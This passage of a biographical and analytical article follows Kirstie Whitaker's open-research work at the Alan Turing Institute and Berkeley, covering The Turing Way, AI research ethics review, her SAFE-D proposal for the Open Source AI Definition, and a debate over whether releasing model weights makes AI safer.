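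Sharan and colleagues placed ten of the institute's projects on the grid. They put The Turing Way at level 5, where groups within the community make their own decisions, and the other nine at level 2 or 3, where communities give feedback or take part in activities without much control. The lower ratings aren't necessarily a failing, because some of the projects were new and a partnership with a drug company can share less control. But The Turing Way looks like an exception rather than a typical result of hiring a community manager. Sharan and colleagues had also worked on the projects they rated.

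Funding was a weak point because each post depended on the budget of a temporary project. Whitaker has called insecure employment the biggest obstacle to open research, and her own programme could not remove it by creating new job titles. Sharan and colleagues recommend that institutions invest in the teams, which would help if an institution agreed to pay for its team between projects.

### Autism and long-term illness

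The AutSPACEs project was built with autistic people. In 2019 Whitaker was using participatory citizen science, in which members of the public help to shape research as well as supplying data, to teach non-autistic people how to support autistic friends and colleagues. Autistic people have a strong claim to help design such a project because they know what support they find useful. Taking part also takes up their time, a burden that Whitaker and Guest accused open science of ignoring. Sharan and colleagues note that participatory projects can involve the public as paid consultants as well as volunteers.

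The research support facility for AI on multiple long-term conditions began in 2021. Its task was to connect several consortia of researchers studying people with more than one long-term illness, so that the investment in their work would have practical effects. Whitaker worked on the facility, which had a community manager from its first year. In 2024 Sharan and colleagues placed it at level 2 on their grid, meaning that it invited feedback from its community.

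Research of this kind relies on patient records, which limits how far a team can copy The Turing Way. For sensitive health projects, Sharan and colleagues describe trusted research environments, secure computer systems that only authorised researchers can enter. They also recommend "inner source", the use of open-source practices inside a closed group. For example, one consortium could review and reuse another's code for grouping patients by illness without moving any records. Outsiders could not check the results, but more people would see the code than if each team worked alone.

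### Use and changed practice

The Alan Turing Institute's *The tools, practices and systems programme's response to Reproducibility and Research Integrity* was the programme's evidence to a parliamentary inquiry on that subject. The case study on The Turing Way is a better sign of influence than the submission, because it names three official documents that the handbook informed: the Goldacre Review of how the health service uses data for research, a technology charter from the Mayor of London, and the government's strategy for "reproducible analytical pipelines", which replace manual steps in official statistics with code that analysts can rerun. The strategy is the most relevant because it concerns how government analysts do their daily work, though they may not have followed it.

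Most of the other evidence concerns use. Counts of visitors and contributors show that people found the handbook and thought it worth their time, but don't show whether their next analysis was easier to reproduce. The Digital Public Goods Alliance's *The Turing Way* (2024) certifies that the handbook meets the alliance's standard for design and development, but doesn't assess the handbook's effects either.

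The Turing Way Practitioners Hub came closer to observing practice. From June to December 2023 it trained one or more experts from each of five organisations: the Office for National Statistics, Genomics England, the British Antarctic Survey, Energy Systems Catapult and the haulage company DigiHaul. The experts attended workshops, received coaching and wrote case studies about their own workplaces. DigiHaul's head of data, Wenjia Tang, found the conversations helpful and said the company was exploring whether shared data could reduce empty lorry journeys. A plan from someone who has just finished a course is encouraging but weak evidence of change. A better test would have counted how many of each organisation's analyses a colleague could rerun, using samples from before the training and a year after it.

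An independent panel reviewed the first five years of the institute as a whole, rather than TPS. It found clear value in the institute's work but called its governance "not fit for purpose", according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute governance ‘not fit for purpose’* (2024).

### The institute's turn to defence

Whitaker had been at Berkeley for about six months when, in July 2025, the technology secretary Peter Kyle wrote to the institute's chair asking the institute to put defence and national security first. This would be a significant change, according to the BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence* (2025), because the institute had recently done more work on responsible AI and ethics. In August, staff complained to the Charity Commission that the institute was at risk of collapse because Kyle had threatened to withdraw its funding if it did not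 comply. The BBC's *UK's Turing AI Institute responds to staff anger about defence focus* puts the government's funding at £100 million. The institute's leaders admitted that recent months had been "challenging" for staff.

The chief executive, Jean Innes, stepped down in September. Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention* reports that the institute then closed, spun out or completed 78 projects that did not fit its new direction. Claridge's *Turing Institute launches new science and innovation programme* (2025) reports that health and the environment remained in the new programme alongside defence. UKRI's later *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* found scientific excellence but judged that value for money and strategic alignment were "not yet satisfactory". The reviewers wanted a single mission centred on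 national resilience, security and defence, and UKRI asked for a plan by September 2026.

It is unclear what became of TPS. Computer Weekly does not list the 78 projects, and the published accounts of the new programme do not mention TPS. Staff who left took some of its ideas with them. Malvika Sharan, who led the community managers and co-led The Turing Way, is now senior director of data science at St. Jude Children's Research Hospital in the United States. She has also set up a cooperative that connects research community managers across organisations, according to Hartzenberg (2025), in *CW26*.

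The Turing Way continued after Whitaker left. She had already begun to spread its leadership more widely, proposing in May 2024 that she and Sharan run it with the chairs of its working groups, which then covered translation, accessibility, infrastructure and Book Dashes. The Turing Way's *Governance Roles* describes the Steering Committee that followed in 2025, which also included representatives of the working groups for community management and for funding and sustainability.

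The project needed the funding group. In June 2025 The Turing Way's *Get to Know Our Steering Committee* (2025) announced changes to its funding and its paid delivery team. The Digital Public Goods Alliance's entry, last reviewed that August, still named the Alan Turing Institute as host and funder, but it is unclear how much the institute was still paying. Volunteers and staff nevertheless held three Book Dashes and 18 Collaboration Cafés in 2025, and The Turing Way (2026) invited applications for another Book Dash in April 2026. The project's members knew how to run it, so it could outlast a change of priorities at its host, at least for a year or so. Keeping 350 chapters up to date with fewer paid staff will be harder.

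### Executive director at Berkeley

Whitaker returned in January 2025 to Berkeley, where she had earned her doctorate. The most recent source, a speaker profile that was online on the conference site Sessionize in February 2026, still listed her as executive director of the Berkeley Institute for Data Science.

The university advertised the job in 2024. The executive director manages the institute's budget, staff and buildings, and works with an executive committee on strategy and fundraising, according to the University of California's *BIDS Executive Director (0379U) Job #66626*. Whitaker works under a faculty director, the statistician Fernando Pérez, so she does not have sole charge of the institute's scientific direction.

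Much of the institute's work supports two open-source communities. Project Jupyter makes notebooks that combine code, results and explanation in one document, and the Scientific Python community maintains widely used packages for research computing. The institute helped shape several of these tools, including NumPy, which handles large tables of numbers, and JupyterHub, which lets a class or laboratory use notebooks on a shared computer.

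In October 2025 the institute became the first paying member of 2i2c, an organisation that runs open-source computing services for researchers (Holdgraf, *BIDS joins as 2i2c's first premier member organization*). The institute gives 2i2c money and advice, and the two work together on JupyterHub. Whitaker said the partnership would let Berkeley support the development of open-source infrastructure across institutions. The partnership applies the main idea of TPS in a different way, with one institution helping to pay for the upkeep of tools that many others use. Membership fees could give maintainers steadier support than project grants if enough other institutions join.

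The institute has since begun to help run mybinder.org, a free service that started there. The service opens a public code repository as a working notebook in a web browser, so a reader can rerun an analysis without the installation trouble that Mishcon de Reya had with Raphtory. Holdgraf writes in *BIDS joins the mybinder.org federation with help from 2i2c* that the institute's servers use a different cloud company from the existing servers, which makes it less likely that one company's failure will stop the whole service.

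Other people founded or run some of the institute's projects. Berkeley's Open Source Program Office, which coordinates open-source work across the university, is part of the institute. It dates from May 2024 and has its own executive director, Jarrod Millman, according to Berkeley OSPO's *About*. In May 2025 the institute and the university's investment arm announced the AI Futures Lab, a centre for research and new companies with about 5,000 square feet of space and a shared online workspace built on Jupyter. The University of California's *Visionary partnership between UC Investments and Berkeley Institute for Data Science* names Pérez, the engineer Ken Goldberg and the investment chief Jagdeep Singh Bachher as founders, and does not mention Whitaker.

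## Ethical review and open source AI

While directing TPS, Whitaker also chaired the Alan Turing Institute's research ethics committee and co-wrote a report on why such committees struggle with AI. In a research ethics review, a committee or office examines a planned study before the work begins. The practice grew out of medical scandals, and its main purpose is to protect study participants, but AI research can also harm people who are not participants.

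A team that trains a program to guess people's sexual orientation from photographs they have posted online has no participants to ask for consent, and many ethics guidelines exempt data that is already public. The people most at risk are those whose photographs someone later feeds into the program. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Looking before we leap* (2022) lists several such projects that passed ethics review, including image recognition systems purported to identify homosexuality or criminality.

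### What the 2022 report found

The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how data and AI affect society, produced the report with the University of Exeter and the Turing. Whitaker co-wrote it with Mylene Petermann, Niccolo Tempini, Ismael Kherroubi Garcia and Andrew Strait. They reviewed earlier research, held workshops with 42 people from public and private research institutions, and interviewed eight experts.

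They found that timing was a problem as well as scope. A committee usually reviews a project once, before it starts, when it may not yet be clear what the finished model will do or who will use it. Committee members are often unpaid volunteers with little training in AI. Companies have more resources for ethics review, but many keep their procedures and decisions secret.

Whitaker and her co-authors recommended that researchers describe the wider social effects of their work, and that committees review high-risk projects more than once, for example when the team collects data and again before it publishes. They also wanted committees to include people the research might affect, and institutions to pay for members' time. These recommendations are sensible but rest on expert opinion. The authors had no data on whether a second or third review prevents harm.

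Oxford's central ethics committee read the report and the Turing's ethics policy when it began to reconsider its own rules in 2023. *Ethics Review of AI research* (Kerasidou, Melham and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop that followed. The participants, all from Oxford, wanted faster decisions and specialist advisers. They also wanted periodic reviews, because a team may switch to a better AI technique after a committee has approved the old one. They thought the existing ethical principles still worked, whereas the 2022 report called for a new international set. Some also worried that committees would treat a project too strictly just because it used AI.

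### How the Turing reviews research

PyData's 2021 profile names Whitaker as chair of the Turing's committee, the Ethics Advisory Group, but there seems to be no public account of what she decided or changed in that role. Kherroubi Garcia managed the group from April 2020 to January 2022. According to Kherroubi Garcia's online CV, the job included doing the first review of every application and designing a new committee process and questionnaire. The questionnaire drew on The Turing Way and on guidance by David Leslie, the institute's director of ethics.

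The *Turing Ethics Advisory Group practice application form*, completed by Turing Data Stories, a volunteer project that publishes worked analyses of open data, shows that the group asked about consent, privacy and security. It also asked about any other "individual, societal or ecological harms", which covers people outside the study. The project expected many stories by different authors, so it made the unusual request that the group approve a review procedure run by the project's own contributors. Authors would check their plans against a list, and other contributors would review each story before publication.

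The Alan Turing Institute's board approved the current ethical review process, Turing Research Ethics (TREx), in November 2021. The *Turing Research Ethics (TREx) Policy* requires review of all original research by the institute's staff, and of outside research to which the institute contributes staff time or computing, even if the project has no human participants. Projects with a looser connection to the institute also require review if a reasonable person would be likely to raise ethical concerns about them.

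The lead researcher fills in a screening form and then a full submission, which the governance office sorts into one of four categories:

- **A:** the submission does not meet the basic criteria, and the researcher may revise it.
- **B:** the office expects few concerns or none.
- **C:** the office expects some concerns.
- **D:** there are significant concerns, or the panel wants a second opinion.

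For categories B to D, at least one reviewer with relevant expertise reads the submission and passes it to a panel of three to nine members. The chief executive makes the final decision on category D. Researchers must meet any reasonable conditions attached to an approval, but they can ignore recommendations.

The process covers much more than traditional ethics review, but it has two weaknesses. The institute largely reviews its own research, since most panel members should be its own staff or secondees and an outside lay member is optional. The process also includes less repeated review than Whitaker's report recommended. In 2022 the Turing was planning to review projects continuously, from design through to publication. The policy instead provides for one main review, preferably before the research starts, and possible checks on whether researchers have met the conditions.

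The SAFE-D principles are five goals for AI projects: safety and sustainability, accountability, fairness, explainability, and data stewardship. The Turing built them into TREx, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Operationalising the SAFE-D principles for Open Source AI*. The published policy does not mention them but directs reviewers to apply an ethics framework kept on the institute's internal site, so outsiders cannot see how much the principles affect a decision. A version that the Turing developed with the UK Ministry of Justice is public. The Alan Turing Institute's *SAFE-D Principles (text only)* (2025) has project teams work through exercises and questionnaires during design and development.

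### The proposal to the Open Source Initiative

In September 2023 Whitaker, Leslie and Victoria Kwan, the institute's research ethics manager, took the principles to the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source software and was running a webinar series on what "open source AI" should mean. Leslie explained the principles and Kwan described their use in TREx. Whitaker then proposed that the new definition include reflection on each principle.

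The Turing can refuse to approve a project, but an open source project with volunteers in 20 countries may have no ethics committee. Under her proposal, a shared definition could ask such projects to do the ethical review themselves, much as Turing Data Stories had planned to do. Whitaker argued that open source projects already had suitable habits, and matched one or more to each principle.

| Principle | What it asks for | Open practice Whitaker pairs with it |
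|---|---|---|
| Safety and sustainability | A secure, reliable system, and attention to its social effects throughout its life | A broad community that takes part throughout development |
| Accountability | Clear responsibility for decisions and a route to redress | Codes of conduct, and public requests for comment on proposed changes |
| Fairness | Equitable treatment and action against bias | A clear account of how the project considers equity, and shared tools for reporting bias |
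| Explainability | Useful information about an outcome and the process behind it | Access to source code, data and documentation |
| Data stewardship | Sound data and protection of privacy | Standard descriptions of datasets, and records of how people gathered and used the data |

"Open source practices already deliver safe and ethical AI," Whitaker wrote in *Open source practices underpinning the SAFE-D principles*, her slides for the session. She added in a footnote, "Depending on how you define open source!" Her case is most convincing for accountability and explainability, because open projects have published their code and argued over changes in public for decades. Her case for fairness is more of a hope, since the slides describe what the community "can" do with bias-reporting tools, and she had herself criticised open communities for excluding people in the #bropenscience article.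 For safety, she quoted the programmer Eric Raymond's line "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", which holds only if enough skilled people look at the code.

### A health model with private data

The principle of data stewardship matters most when a project cannot share its data. For example, a team at the Turing might use 200,000 patient records that it cannot publish to train a model that predicts which people with both diabetes and heart disease will need hospital care within a year.

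After ethics review, the team would work on the records inside the Data Safe Haven, the Turing's trusted research environment. The records stay private, but the system around them is open. Other institutions can freely use and adapt its software to build their own environment, according to SATRE's *Alan Turing Institute Data Safe Haven*. In Whitaker's terms, the team could still do a good deal in public:

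- For safety, it could invite patients and doctors to help choose what the model predicts and to report problems.
- For accountability, it could name who approved each use of the records and explain how to object.
- For fairness, it could publish error rates for different ages and ethnic groups.
- For explainability, it could release the training code and instructions.
- For data stewardship, it could describe where the records came from, what each column means and which patients are missing.

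A second hospital could then run the code on its own patients' data to see whether the results replicate. But outsiders could not check reproducibility without permission to enter the secure environment.

The trained model raises a further difficulty, because AI systems can leak their training data. Michael Meehan warned of this in another talk in the same series, which the Open Source Initiative's *Deep Dive* (2023) summarises. If the risk were serious, the team might have to keep the model private too. It would then have followed all five of Whitaker's practices as far as it could, yet have released no model that anyone else could use.

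### "LLaMA2 is not open"

Two months later Whitaker presented the same pairings at the Munin Conference on scholarly publishing. She made her main claim slightly more cautiously this time, saying that open scholarship practices were "ready to deliver" safe and ethical AI, with "a little more work to do to promote and normalise them".

Whitaker was blunter about the AI industry, writing "LLaMA2 is not open" in *Safe, ethical, and open research in the age of AI*, her slides for the talk. Meta had called Llama 2 open source but had released it only as open weights, meaning the trained model's numerical parameters without its training data or full code. On the same slide, she quoted the researcher Mark Dingemanse, who called Meta's wording "positively misleading".

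Whitaker also wrote that "publicly" available data is not open. A novelist may let anyone read a chapter online without giving a company permission to train a model on it. She said the technology was harming creators, and pointed to the Authors Guild's lawsuit against OpenAI and the strikes by Hollywood writers and actors. The lawsuit and strikes are evidence of a dispute and don't prove harm, but her distinction between public and open is sound. It also applies to the ethics guidelines that exempt public data from review.

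Her third complaint was that industry dominated the conversation about AI. She cited research by Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, which found that about 70 per cent of people with a doctorate in AI work in industry, and added that academics could not afford AI research. She saw "very little incentive" to work on safe and equitable AI for the public good.

### The definition of October 2024

The Open Source Initiative adopted its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024, after consulting more than 50 volunteers from about 30 countries. Under the definition, anyone must be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it. Pythia, OLMo and T5 were among the models that passed. Llama 2 failed, as Whitaker would have expected. The Open Source Initiative reports that volunteers had tried to check 13 systems, but most could not finish because they could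 not find the necessary documents. Their difficulty supports Whitaker's emphasis on documentation.

The definition did not adopt her main proposal. None of the four freedoms concerns safety, fairness or accountability, so a model can qualify even if its developers never considered whom it might harm. There is a good argument for leaving those goals out, because freedom to use a system "for any purpose" is hard to combine with a rule that the system must be safe, and somebody would have to judge whether it was. Requiring developers to publish some reflection on each principle would avoid this conflict, but they could easily treat it as one more form to fill in.

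The two are closer on data. The definition requires developers to release the code and parameters but not the training data, which they must describe in enough detail for a skilled person to build a roughly equivalent system. Whitaker likewise accepted that some data must stay closed, as long as developers are open about how they gathered and used it.

Critics objected to this compromise. Kühn (2024), in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”*, argued that the public cannot reproduce a system without fuller disclosure of its training data. He accused the initiative of acting too soon and of lowering its standard so that some existing models would pass. In its defence, the initiative said that companies were already misusing the term and that European regulators might define it first. Kühn replied that the initiative had no trademark on "open source" and so could not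 stop Meta from using the words. He would have preferred to call the document a set of recommendations, and admitted that he did not yet know exactly where to draw the line on training data.

His objection applies to Whitaker's proposal too. Under explainability she counted access to data as part of the foundation of open source, but under data stewardship she allowed exceptions. These are easy to justify for hospital records, but much harder for a company that has copied text from the web and does not want to list its sources.

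Kühn also asked why novelists, painters and musicians had not helped to draft the definition. Whitaker had raised the treatment of creators a year earlier. In the same webinar series, she helped organise a Turing Way panel on content moderators, data labellers and others whose work AI depends on.

### Does openness make AI safer?

Many people share Whitaker's belief that openness helps safety. Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which has 1,821 signatures, accepts that people can abuse open models but argues that public scrutiny makes technology safer.

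The main objection to releasing a model's weights is that the developer cannot recall them. When maintainers fix a bug in open source software, most users install the new version, but if a model is found to help with cyberattacks, an attacker can keep the old version even after the developer releases a safer one. Attackers can also retrain a model to remove its safeguards. Public scrutiny is less useful too, because nobody can find a dangerous ability by reading billions of weights, as a programmer might find a bug by reading code. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) therefore considers other ways to pursue the aims of open source, as well as the risks and benefits of release.

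The objection has become more serious since Whitaker's talks because newer open-weight models are far more capable than Llama 2. Developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the released model lacks that knowledge, but an attacker may be able to teach it the missing material.

None of this refutes Whitaker's whole argument. She was defending documentation, public decisions and broad participation, and a company can adopt all of these without releasing the weights of a dangerous model. But her claim that open practices deliver safe AI does not address deliberate misuse. The Data Safe Haven suggests one possible answer: publish the software and rules but control access to the sensitive part. Outside researchers could similarly study a powerful model without taking a copy, though Whitaker does not appear to have proposed this for model weights.

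She has said little in public about the risks of the most capable AI systems. The phrase "frontier AI risk" appears in her Munin slides only in a quotation from the Bletchley Declaration, which governments had agreed at an AI safety summit that month. She may have said more aloud than the slides show. She seems to have made no public statement on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, or on whether developers should release the weights of highly capable models. The safety concerns she has written about are security, reliability, bias, data handling and the treatment of the people affected. The only talk on her Sessionize profile is still the SAFE-D session from 2023.
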